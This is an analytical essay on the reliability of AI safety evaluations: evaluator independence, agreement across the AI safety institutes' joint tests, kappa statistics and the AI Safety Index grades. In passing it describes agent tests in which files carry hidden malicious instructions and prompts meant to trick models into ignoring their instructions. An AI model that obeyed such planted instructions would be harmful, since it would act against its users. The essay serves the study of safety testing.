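Gujarat's regulator could assign auditors by lot because it had plenty of them. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could take. Of the few dozen organisations that evaluate AI, perhaps three or four could credibly test a model for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. A lottery among three evaluators would send the same team back to the same developer about a third of the time, and the team would know to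 expect this.

A shortage of evaluators also weakens the threat of exclusion. An Indian regulator can strike off one of 42 audit firms without much trouble. A public authority that struck off one of three biology evaluators would have only two left, so it might overlook a slanted report, and the evaluators would know that. Training more evaluators would therefore make the threat more credible as well as add capacity.

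The pooled fund that Tech Policy Press described might help pay for that growth. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. That combines two of the Gujarat reforms, as does the payment fund in the IVO paper. But the plan relies on companies being willing to contribute, and the case of the accountants' institute shows the risk of an industry paying for its own overseer. Companies would find it harder to withhold a compulsory levy like the PCAOB's after a harsh report.

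#### A truth that is harder to check

The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same technique, and compared it with a legal limit. No one can check an AI evaluator's finding that a model poses a "high" risk in the same way. A second team can rerun the tests and rescore the answers, which would expose invented figures, but it cannot measure the risk itself, so it cannot easily tell a deliberately skewed grade from an honest difference of opinion.

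Bias is also easier to detect when an assessor produces many results. Each Gujarat auditor took many readings at several plants, so the researchers could average out the natural variation in pollution and see which auditors consistently reported too little. An evaluator that publishes four reports a year gives a checker far less data. If the checker disagrees with one of the four grades, the evaluator can reasonably attribute the disagreement to chance.

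One way round this is to plant a case where the overseer already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the agent reports it. In AI, a developer could deliberately train a model to behave dangerously in a known way and give it to an evaluator as an ordinary candidate for release. The evaluator would look incompetent if it missed the behaviour, and compromised if it found the behaviour but played it down. The developer would have to cooperate and the overseer would have to keep the secret, which may be difficult in such a small field. Planted cases would also test only for dangers that someone already knows how to build into a model.

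#### Readers who want strict assessors

The good results of peer review in accounting depended on readers who cared about audit quality. Hilary and Lennox assume that a typical company wants a high-quality auditor because investors charge less for capital when they trust the accounts. That is plausible for a listed company, but an AI developer has less reason to want the strictest evaluator unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer insists on one. If AI institutes or accreditors published graded reviews of evaluators, developers might use them to find lenient ones, much as accounting firms seem to have sought lenient reviewers by dropping those who had criticised them.

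Enforcement also matters. The plants in Gujarat that cleaned up were the ones that expected the regulator to close them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off power or water to about one plant in ten. American AI companies face nothing comparable, though the European Commission can now fine developers under the AI Act. Without a penalty for the developer, a truthful report may still inform the public, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it to make a model safer.

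Peer review among governments would probably be gentler than peer review among rivals. Institutes in allied countries do not compete for clients, and accountants were milder when they reviewed firms they did not compete with. An institute could invite a rival evaluator or a sceptical academic to join the team that reviews it. The outsider might be unfair, but the institute could reply in public, and readers would see both the criticism and the reply.

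## What happened when AI institutes ran the same tests

In the Gujarat back-checks, a second team took the same reading at the same outlet. AI institutes have tried something similar in the Network's three joint tests. The Network organised them to improve its members' methods and treated the models' scores as a by-product, but the results are still the best public evidence of how closely government evaluators agree when they try to measure the same thing.

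| Joint test | Who ran it | What other members did | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Discussed the results | Scores, because of software settings and prompts |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each | Translated prompts, judged answers | Verdicts of automated and human judges |
| Hacking, February 2025 | UK | Supplied a test, translated tasks, helped with analysis | Nothing to compare, since one institute ran it |
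| Fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Translated tasks, judged the agents' behaviour | Verdicts of automated and human judges |
| Hacking, July 2025 | UK, EU, Australia | Helped with analysis | Scores, because of the models' settings and the choice of test |

Nine members took part in both 2025 exercises: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The United States helped analyse the hacking results in February 2025. It is not listed as a participant for July, although the institutes used a version of one hacking test that the US institute had built.

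### One model, three scores

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that Meta had released for anyone to download. One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. All three institutes put eight solved examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning before answering. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples.

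The institutes' scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The teams then shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text. If the limit cuts the reasoning short, or the software picks up the wrong number, a problem that the model can solve counts as a failure. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore scored 96.2%, the US 96.4% and the UK 94.8%.

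The mistake had made the model look weaker than it was. That is harmless in a test of school mathematics, but in a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the same mistake would be falsely reassuring. A score of 89.9% is plausible, so Singapore's team might never have looked for a fault if two other institutes had not obtained higher scores.

The institutes also gave the model SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. This time they deliberately used different prompts. The British institute gave basic instructions with no examples and got a score of 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US institute gave detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving the prompt and got 82.7. These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the right answers a model finds with how many of its answers are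 right. The gap came from the choice of prompts, not from mistakes, so debugging would not close it.

Which of the three scores is right depends on the question. Someone who wants to know the most the model can do should prefer the American figure, and someone who wants to know what an ordinary user would get might prefer the British one. Readers of a report that gives only "the model's reading score" couldn't make that choice.

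### How laboratories compare results

Laboratories that calibrate instruments have a standard way of deciding whether two results conflict. Two laboratories that measure the same steel block will almost never get exactly the same length, so they ask whether the difference is larger than their stated uncertainties can explain:

E = (a − b) / √(Ua² + Ub²)

Here a and b are the two results, and Ua and Ub are their uncertainties, each about two standard errors. For a test score, the standard error is roughly how much the score would vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar questions. The results are compatible if E lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise, at least one laboratory has probably made a mistake or underestimated its uncertainty. Suppose one laboratory measures the block at 100.02 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.03 mm, and another measures it at 100.12 mm, with an uncertainty of 0.04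 mm. The difference is 0.10 and the square root is 0.05, so E has a size of 2 and the laboratories disagree.

To apply this to the pilot, a reader has to know what the published uncertainties mean. The Network gave the British score on GSM8K as 94.8 ± 0.6 and the American score as 96.4 ± 0.5, without explaining the ± values. They can be checked, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and the standard error of a proportion p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 0.61 points for the British score and 0.51 for the American one. The published values therefore match one standard error, and U is twice as large, at 1.2 and 1.0:

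E = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(1.2² + 1.0²) = 1.6 / 1.56 ≈ 1.02

That is just over the threshold. If a reader took the ± values to be two standard errors already, E would be about 2 and the disagreement would look clear. With unrounded standard errors, E falls to almost exactly 1. The final British and American scores are therefore a borderline case, and the conclusion can change depending on how a reader interprets the unlabelled ±.

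Singapore published no uncertainty, but the same formula gives about 0.8 points for its first score and 0.5 for its corrected one.

| Scores compared on GSM8K | Difference (points) | E |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore (first) and US | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Singapore (first) and UK | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Singapore (corrected) and US | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Singapore (corrected) and UK | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| UK and US | 1.6 | 1.0 |

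The statistic would have flagged Singapore's first result, even though the result's own standard error gave no sign of a problem. Two standard errors on either side of 89.9% gives a range of about 88% to 92%, and the corrected score is well outside it. The standard error covers only the chance variation in which questions are in the test, so a software fault can shift a score by six points without making it look less certain.

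These values of E are rough because the formula assumes that the two results vary independently, but the institutes all used the same problems. If GSM8K contains a few unusually easy problems, all the scores rise together. The two results then share some of their uncertainty, so the formula tends to understate how much they disagree.

Judging by the scores, the model got about 69 problems wrong in the British run and about 48 in the American run. If the British run missed every problem that the American run missed, plus 21 more, every difference between the runs would favor the American one, and E would be about 2.3. If the two runs missed entirely different problems, E would be just under 1. The institutes could calculate E from their logs by counting the problems that only one of the two runs got right.

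On SQuAD 2.0, E for the British and American scores is about 9 because of a deliberate difference in prompts. A laboratory would normally treat such a value as evidence of a serious fault. The statistic can show that two institutes did not measure the same thing, but finding out why takes further investigation.

### A grade boundary at 90%

If the institutes had reported grades instead of percentages, a score of 90% or more might have earned an A, and a score from 80% to just under 90% a B. Singapore would then have given the model a B at first and an A after the correction, even though the model had not changed. Two more correct answers out of 1,319 would have been enough to raise the first result to an A.

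In this example, the grade would not have shown how close the first result was to the boundary or how large the correction was. A minister who heard that Singapore had given the model a B and the United States an A might reasonably have concluded that the two institutes saw it very differently, or that one of them was lenient. Singapore's staff were competent and honest, but their B would not have been defensible, because both other institutes would have given an A.

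Moving a grade boundary can change which institutes' scores get the same grade. If an A required 95%, the corrected Singaporean score and the American score would get an A, but the British score of 94.8% would not. On SQuAD 2.0, a boundary at 80 would give the American score a different grade from the other two.

One remedy is to withhold a grade when the uncertainty range crosses a grade boundary. Singapore's first range of 88% to 92% crosses 90%, so its verdict would have been "cannot tell". That is more honest than a B, but it would not have revealed the fault. The rule works only when the uncertainty is known, and the uncertainty of a verdict such as "high risk" is much harder to quantify than that of a score out of 1,319.

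### Ten languages and an automated judge

The February 2025 exercise, which the Network presented in Paris, had two parts. Singapore and Japan led the language tests, which checked whether the safeguards of two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, still work in languages other than English. Members translated 699 English prompts into nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 prompts. They covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

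A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people from the institutes then judged the same answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the model and the human judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the automated judge often accepted.

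These percentages probably make the automated judge look better than it was. In one set of 400 Japanese answers from the first model, humans rejected 81, and the judge flagged only 41 of them. For the second model, humans rejected 30, and the judge flagged 11 of them. The judge never rejected an answer that humans had accepted. It disagreed with humans about whether an answer was acceptable 10% of the time for the first model and under 5% for the second, because most of the answers were harmless. But a safety evaluator's purpose is to find harmful answers, and the judge missed about half of them from the first model and nearly two thirds from the second.

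The human reviewers were not fully reliable either. In the Japanese part, they could see which model had written an answer and the automated judge's verdict, which may have influenced their own. Some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. When French and English reviewers assessed two answers with similar content about disabling copyright protection, the English reviewer found too little detail for the answer to be usable, but the French reviewer did not. Vij and colleagues recommend blind judging and clearer rules for borderline cases.

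The correct response to a shared test prompt can also differ between countries. Canada's reviewers noticed that one prompt, meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, made no sense under Canadian law because the poem had been out of copyright there since 2016. An institute that followed the shared scoring rules exactly would have marked a legally correct answer as a failure.

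Britain ran all the hacking tests itself. It tested Mistral Large on 40 professional-level hacking tasks, ten times each in two languages, and on 13,000 prompts from a French test, also ten times each. Other members then studied the records. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), agreeing on prompts and software in advance saved time that the pilot had spent reconciling results.

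This was more efficient, but it lost the independent comparison that had made the pilot informative. Singapore's fault came to light because three teams had set up the same test separately. When one institute runs a test and the others read its records, the readers may spot a strange answer, but they have no second score to compare with the first.

### Agents and faulty tasks

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. Members published the results at a meeting in Vancouver. The aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

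Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that results can vary for many more reasons when an evaluation covers a system or several agents instead of only a model.

In the tests on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as sending money from stolen accounts. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that, on average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. A difference of two points is only about three tasks in any one language, so small gaps between languages mean little.

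Two automated judges assessed the agents this time, and members left their verdicts off the human judges' sheets. The automated judges did worse than in the language tests, though the models and tasks had also changed. One disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin but were usually more lenient otherwise. In the stolen-accounts task, for example, they judged the request harmless. If several institutes used the same lenient judge, their scores could agree closely and still all be too high.

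A safe result did not always mean the agent had behaved well. Canada's team found that one model scored as safer in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information, and concluded that this was because it was worse at following the malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

#### Three institutes on the same hacking tasks

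The European Union's AI Office ran the hacking tests with the British and Australian institutes, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The three bodies gave two openly available models 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode, with ten attempts at each task. Each first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then changed some settings to see what difference this made.

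Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. The choice of test mattered most. With the standard settings, one model solved about 68% of Intercode attempts and 11% of Cybench attempts. If two evaluators each report "hacking ability" from a different one of these tests, the difference between their scores will mostly reflect the tests.

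The same model also gave different results on the same task. In Intercode, one model both solved and failed 45 of the 79 tasks across repeated attempts, and the other model did so on 39. A back-check would therefore have to repeat each task several times. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five.

The agents also ran into faults in the tests. In one Intercode task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent had to download a file from an address that the test environment could not reach, although a person could open it in an ordinary browser. Both models failed that task in every attempt. A search for key phrases found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The faults may not have caused all of those failures, since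 a better agent might have worked around them.

Repetition cannot catch a shared error like this one. Any institute that ran the task with the misnamed file would have got a similarly low score, and E for any two of them would probably have been close to zero. People found the faults by reading the records of what the agents had done and asking why the agents had failed.

The report also contains a mistake, despite its many contributors. The detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues shows that Model E did worse as the testers raised its temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, while Model F was hardly affected. Their list of key findings swaps the two models, so an evaluator who read only the list might tune the wrong one.

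### Cooperation and blind tests

Laboratories use blind comparisons to find out how good each one is. An organiser sends every participant the same item, collects the results before anyone sees another's, and reports whose results differed from the rest. In the pilot, the three institutes instead met every week and fixed their code together. Singapore deserves credit for publishing its first score alongside the corrected one. But the pilot was meant to produce aligned results, so the final agreement is weak evidence of how often each institute would go wrong on its own.

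No one graded the institutes either, or examined their records, staff or independence. An institute could match its peers on GSM8K to a tenth of a point and still choose poor tests for a dangerous capability, or soften its wording when a developer asked. Most of the models were open, so the institutes did not need developers' permission to test them, and the reports on the 2025 exercises did not link results to named models. These conditions removed most of the pressures that shift verdicts in other industries, so the pilot's close scores are no evidence that institutes would resist those pressures.

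Public test questions could cause another shared error, because every institute's score will be too high if a model has seen the questions during training. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that his company keeps its chemistry questions private for this reason. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme that the American standards agency NIST started in July 2026, in which developers can have models tested on hidden data with common scoring. The programme compares models rather than evaluators, but the Network could also use hidden questions.

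The institutes could also borrow the laboratories' procedure. An organiser would fix the model version and the question, let each institute set up its own test, and publish every first result before any debugging. Some institutes might refuse to take part if their early mistakes would be published under their names. Publishing the first results without names would ease that concern, and readers could still use the range of scores to judge how much to trust an evaluation that only one institute has run.

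### The July 2026 best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for evaluators who use existing tests and score the answers automatically. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model in a comparison. Prompts may vary if the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best, but should stay the same if the aim is to compare how models respond to a particular prompt. By this standard, the three SQuAD scores were all legitimate but measured different things.

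Evaluators should refine their prompts on different questions from the ones they use for the final score. Otherwise the prompt may be tailored to those particular questions and the score may be too high. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for refining prompts and 20% to 30% for the final score.

This protects against one error but makes the score less precise. If an institute kept only a quarter of GSM8K's problems for the final score, the score's standard error would double, and the 1.6-point gap between the British and American scores would give an E of only about 0.5. The document says, however, that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

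Other recommendations address problems in the joint tests. Evaluators should start with small trial runs, keep full records of questions, answers and scoring, and note the model version, the provider and their exact code version. They should check an automated judge's verdicts against human verdicts on a representative sample. The document lists standard errors, confidence intervals and credible intervals as suitable ways to report uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so evaluators should always state which measure they are using.

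The Network also recommends that evaluators check early results against scores published by the developer or others, and investigate large gaps. A company hosting a model may run a degraded version without saying so. This check might also have revealed the problem with Singapore's first GSM8K score without help from other institutes. But it could make evaluators less independent. If they look for faults only when their scores differ from the developer's, their corrections will tend to move their scores towards the developer's, and they will miss any fault that happens to produce agreement. It would be fairer to read a sample of records whether or not the scores match.

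The document does not cover agents, tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It also does not cover the interpretation of results, and it sets no threshold for when two evaluators disagree. It therefore omits most of what a developer or minister would want to know about danger. An assessor reviewing an AI institute could still use much of it as a checklist, asking to see the records, the split between questions, and the human checks on the automated judge.

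AISI said in July 2026 that the Network's members would next work on further best practices, especially for agents, where the joint tests had found the most trouble. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint test, so there is no public evidence yet on whether evaluators who follow the document get results that agree more closely than the three institutes' did in 2024.

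## How far graded verdicts can be reproduced

The institutes in the joint tests could compare results because they asked the same questions and counted the right answers. A panel that grades a company's safety practices, or a country's police, has much less to count. The closest check is whether a second, equally competent panel working separately would give the same grade. If two panels often disagree, the grade depends on who sat on the panel, and the reviewed body has good reason to dispute it.

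### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the obvious measure, but it looks high whenever most cases get the same verdict. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction that statisticians call Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two assessors would agree if each kept their own mix of grades but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

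Suppose two assessors examine the same 100 AI evaluators. Each passes 80 of them, and they reach the same verdict on 80.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose two assessors each pass 80% of evaluators. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass an evaluator 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 80% of cases, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, and an evaluator that fails with assessor A has only an even chance of failing with assessor B.

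The automated judge in the Network's language tests shows the same effect with real data. It agreed with the human judges on 90% of the first model's Japanese answers and about 95% of the second's, but kappa fell from 0.62 to 0.52 because the second model gave fewer harmful answers and it was easy to agree on the harmless ones.

Plain kappa treats a disagreement between A and B as no worse than one between A and F. For ordered grades, statisticians use a weighted form that takes account of how far apart the two grades are:

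weighted κ = 1 − (average observed distance / average distance expected by chance)

Two assessors might grade 100 bodies of evidence on a four-step scale, each using every step 25 times, and agree on 60. Plain kappa would be 0.47 however far apart their grades were on the other 40. Weighted kappa also accounts for the size of each disagreement. If the weights are based on the number of steps between grades, it would be 0.68 if all 40 disagreements were one step apart and 0.36 if they were all two steps apart. Many researchers square the number of steps, which would raise the 0.68 to 0.84. A published kappa therefore means little unless its authors state which weights they used.

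There is no natural threshold for a good kappa. Many researchers have adopted the labels of Landis and Koch (1977), who called values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" but admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

### FATF's ratings

No published study appears to have sent two FATF teams to assess the same country, so nobody can calculate a kappa for FATF ratings. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014) criticised the basis for the ratings, arguing in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* that the scheme lacked clear objectives. Without clear objectives, two teams can reasonably disagree about how much the same evidence matters.

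FATF then began grading effectiveness as well as laws. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) reviewed early reports under the new approach in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (AML is anti-money laundering) and argued that assessors lacked the data they needed to judge effectiveness. Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, objected that many of FATF's "outcomes" measure activity, such as supervision and investigations, rather than a reduction in crime. These criticisms are mainly about whether the grades measure the right thing. They give reason to expect disagreement between teams but no estimate of how much.

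FATF relies mostly on procedure to keep its grades consistent. It credits its methodology with ensuring "a level of consistency" and has members check each report for consistency after the plenary adopts it. It also revised the methodology for the current round, for instance by separating banks and other financial firms from businesses such as casinos and estate agents, which makes it clearer what each grade covers. But it publishes no measurements of consistency, and a check against earlier reports would not catch an error that earlier teams had also made.

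Two teams could agree on most grades and still put a country on different follow-up tracks. Suppose a second team had assessed Singapore, agreed with nine of the 11 effectiveness grades, and lowered the other two from "substantial" to "moderate". Kappa would be 0.65, which Landis and Koch would call substantial agreement. Yet Singapore would have had six "moderate" grades instead of four, enough to put it into enhanced follow-up.

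### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the organisers of the large AI research conference NeurIPS (then called NIPS), ran the experiment that FATF has not tried. They sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, neither of which knew the other's decision. Of the 166 papers with two decisions, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43.

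The two committees agreed 74% of the time, while random decisions at the same acceptance rates would have agreed 61% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.33. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the test with 882 papers, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*. The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014. Their analysis suggests that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, since its committee would have to choose among top papers that are hard to separate.

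Cortes and Lawrence returned to the 2014 data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Averaging several reviewers reduces this problem. If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of r, meaning the share of its variation that reflects something other reviewers would also see, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

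kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.5, one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has 0.75, and the average of seven has about 0.88. This is a good reason to use panels. But even a fairly reliable average can produce unstable decisions when many cases are close to the threshold. Averaging also evens out only the differences between reviewers, so it doesn't remove a bias they all share.

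Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with how often other researchers later cited the papers. They found no relationship among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers that were published elsewhere. They concluded that the committees had been good at identifying weak papers but not strong ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but they come from outside the review. Nobody has a comparable outside measure of AI companies' safety, except whether an accident eventually happens.

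These results do not give an expected kappa for AI safety grades. Many conference papers are similar in quality and so hard to separate, whereas AI companies range from those that publish long safety frameworks to those that publish none. Two panels would probably agree more about AI companies overall than about conference papers, but they would be more likely to disagree about companies close together on the grading scale.

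### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents, news reports and benchmark results. They also send each company a survey, which now asks about the company's financial, governance and commercial ties to its outside evaluators.

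The institute selected seven experts, mostly academics, "for their domain expertise and absence of conflicts of interest", and they volunteered their time. They received the evidence on 3 June, and each gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. Grades are based on absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A or an F. Each panellist decides how much weight to give each indicator within a domain.

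The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the panellists' grades in each domain. It then averages the six domain scores with equal weight, so information sharing, with its ten indicators, counts as much as existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), with four. Someone who cares mostly about catastrophe would weight the domains differently, which could change the order of some companies.

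#### How much the letters hide

The Future of Life Institute appears to give a letter grade only when a score reaches that letter's full value. The table compares the institute's grades with those that rounding to the nearest letter would give. The December scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026, rounded to the nearest letter |
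|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67, C+ | 2.66, C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31, C+ | 2.28, C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08, C | 2.01, C | C |
| Meta | 1.10, D | 1.32, D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12, D | 0.88, D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98, D- | 0.87, D- | D |
| xAI | 1.17, D | 0.65, F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02, D | 0.47, F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33, F | F |

Rounding to the nearest letter would raise six of the nine grades and reduce the number of failing companies from three to one. Neither rule is wrong, but the finding that three companies failed depends on the choice of rule.

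OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. The institute's report gives the company a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. In the December edition, as few as three panellists could grade a domain, and the July method specifies no minimum. If three panellists had graded one of OpenAI's domains, one of them could have restored the C+ by changing a grade from C to B-.

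The domain letters also lose information, enough to put two companies in the wrong order. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in the sixth, but Z.ai's overall score is 0.01 higher. The unrounded scores explain this, since an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7.

#### How far the panellists differ

The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate a kappa or even the range of grades behind each average. An average of 2.0 could come from seven panellists who all chose C, or from a panel split between B and D. The written comments show some disagreement. On the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some panellists found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

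Confidentiality protects panellists from pressure by the companies, some of which fund research in the panellists' field. But the institute could publish the grades without names, or just the highest and lowest for each domain. With seven well-known panellists, a company might still guess who gave it an F, but that risk seems modest because the panellists already criticise the companies openly.

The panel has few obvious financial reasons to favour the companies, but its members' views may affect their grades. On the Index's web page, Future of Life Institute quotes panel members David Krueger, who calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Stuart Russell, who says that companies plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Experts may hold these views because of the evidence, and having reached a conclusion shouldn't disqualify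 them. But a panel of specialists in, say, aviation safety or company law might grade more leniently or more harshly overall and still rank the companies in the same order. The ranking may therefore be much easier to reproduce than the letter grades.

The institute also has a stake in two of its 37 indicators. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company can oppose such a ban and still manage its risks well. Panellists are free to ignore both indicators, but a company could fairly object to them.

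#### Changes between editions

Scores fell between the December and July editions for seven of the eight companies in both. The companies may have become less careful, as evidence such as weaker pledges to pause development suggests. But the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and at least two of the eight December panellists left while one new member joined. Any of these changes could move a score by a few hundredths, so OpenAI's slightly lower score does not show that its practices got worse. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to attribute to changes in the panel. The panellists cited reports that its chatbot had generated sexual images of children, and xAI skipped the survey for the first time.

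#### Missing evidence and company replies

Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are true. Four companies received an F for risk assessment, largely because the panellists found little or nothing to assess. An F may be the right grade for a company that should have published its tests, but it would be a misleading estimate of how much testing the company does.

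Comparing companies from different countries adds to the difficulty. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments but follow government standards and sometimes anticipate draft rules. The institute's staff summarise the Chinese rules and let each panellist decide how much weight to give them. This is fairer than ignoring the rules, but two panellists could reasonably reach quite different grades.

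Companies have said little in public about the grades. After the December edition, Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", and xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Neither disputed a particular finding. The published method includes no stage for companies to comment on draft grades, whereas FATF lets a country respond to two drafts. If companies replied publicly to each grade, readers could judge whether they had found a factual error or merely disliked the result.

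### A grading rubric for safety frameworks

Some of the disagreement between graders comes from unclear criteria, which a rubric could reduce. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed one for the policies in which companies describe how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. It has seven criteria:

- Credibility: would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
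- Robustness: does it allow for uncertainty?
- Feasibility: how hard are its commitments to meet?
- Compliance: is the company likely to keep them?
- Empowerment: do the people who carry it out have the power to do so?
- Transparency: can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- External scrutiny: do third parties examine it?

Each criterion has several indicators, 21 in all, and graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, including E. The letters are defined by how well the framework meets the criterion, how much it could improve, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A C means the effort is "just short of commensurate with the stakes", a D means it is not commensurate, an E means it is clearly not, and an F means it is "far from" commensurate. Two careful graders could easily disagree about whether an effort deserves a D or an E.

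The credibility criterion can produce even larger disagreements. Alaga and colleagues want graders to judge a framework by whether it would work, even if current best practice falls short. They mention that the ideal framework might rule out training any leading model until someone can formally verify its safety. A grader who believes this might fail every existing framework. Another, who thinks that good testing and safeguards are enough, might give the best framework a B. Graders can use the rubric to identify where they disagree, but not to settle how dangerous AI is.

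Alaga and colleagues describe three ways to apply the rubric. In a survey, outside researchers grade independently. In a Delphi study, they grade, discuss their reasons in a workshop, and can then change their grades. In an audit, a third party sees confidential documents and interviews key staff. A survey is the easiest to repeat, but its graders know only what the company has published. An auditor knows more, but few people can check the result without the same access.

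A Delphi study can correct simple misunderstandings, such as a grader missing a paragraph of the framework. The grades usually end up closer together, partly because graders have learned something and partly because they have deferred to a confident colleague. Agreement after the workshop is therefore poor evidence that a second panel would agree. The organisers should also publish the grades from before the workshop, much as the Network published Singapore's first mathematics score.

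Alaga and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their rubric. Many criteria are hard to measure objectively, which could make scores inconsistent, and the six letter grades may be hard to tell apart. The criteria count equally, although some surely matter more than others. They also note that only a limited number of people could credibly make the judgements, which would make it harder to find a second panel.

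### Grading the audit or testing each claim

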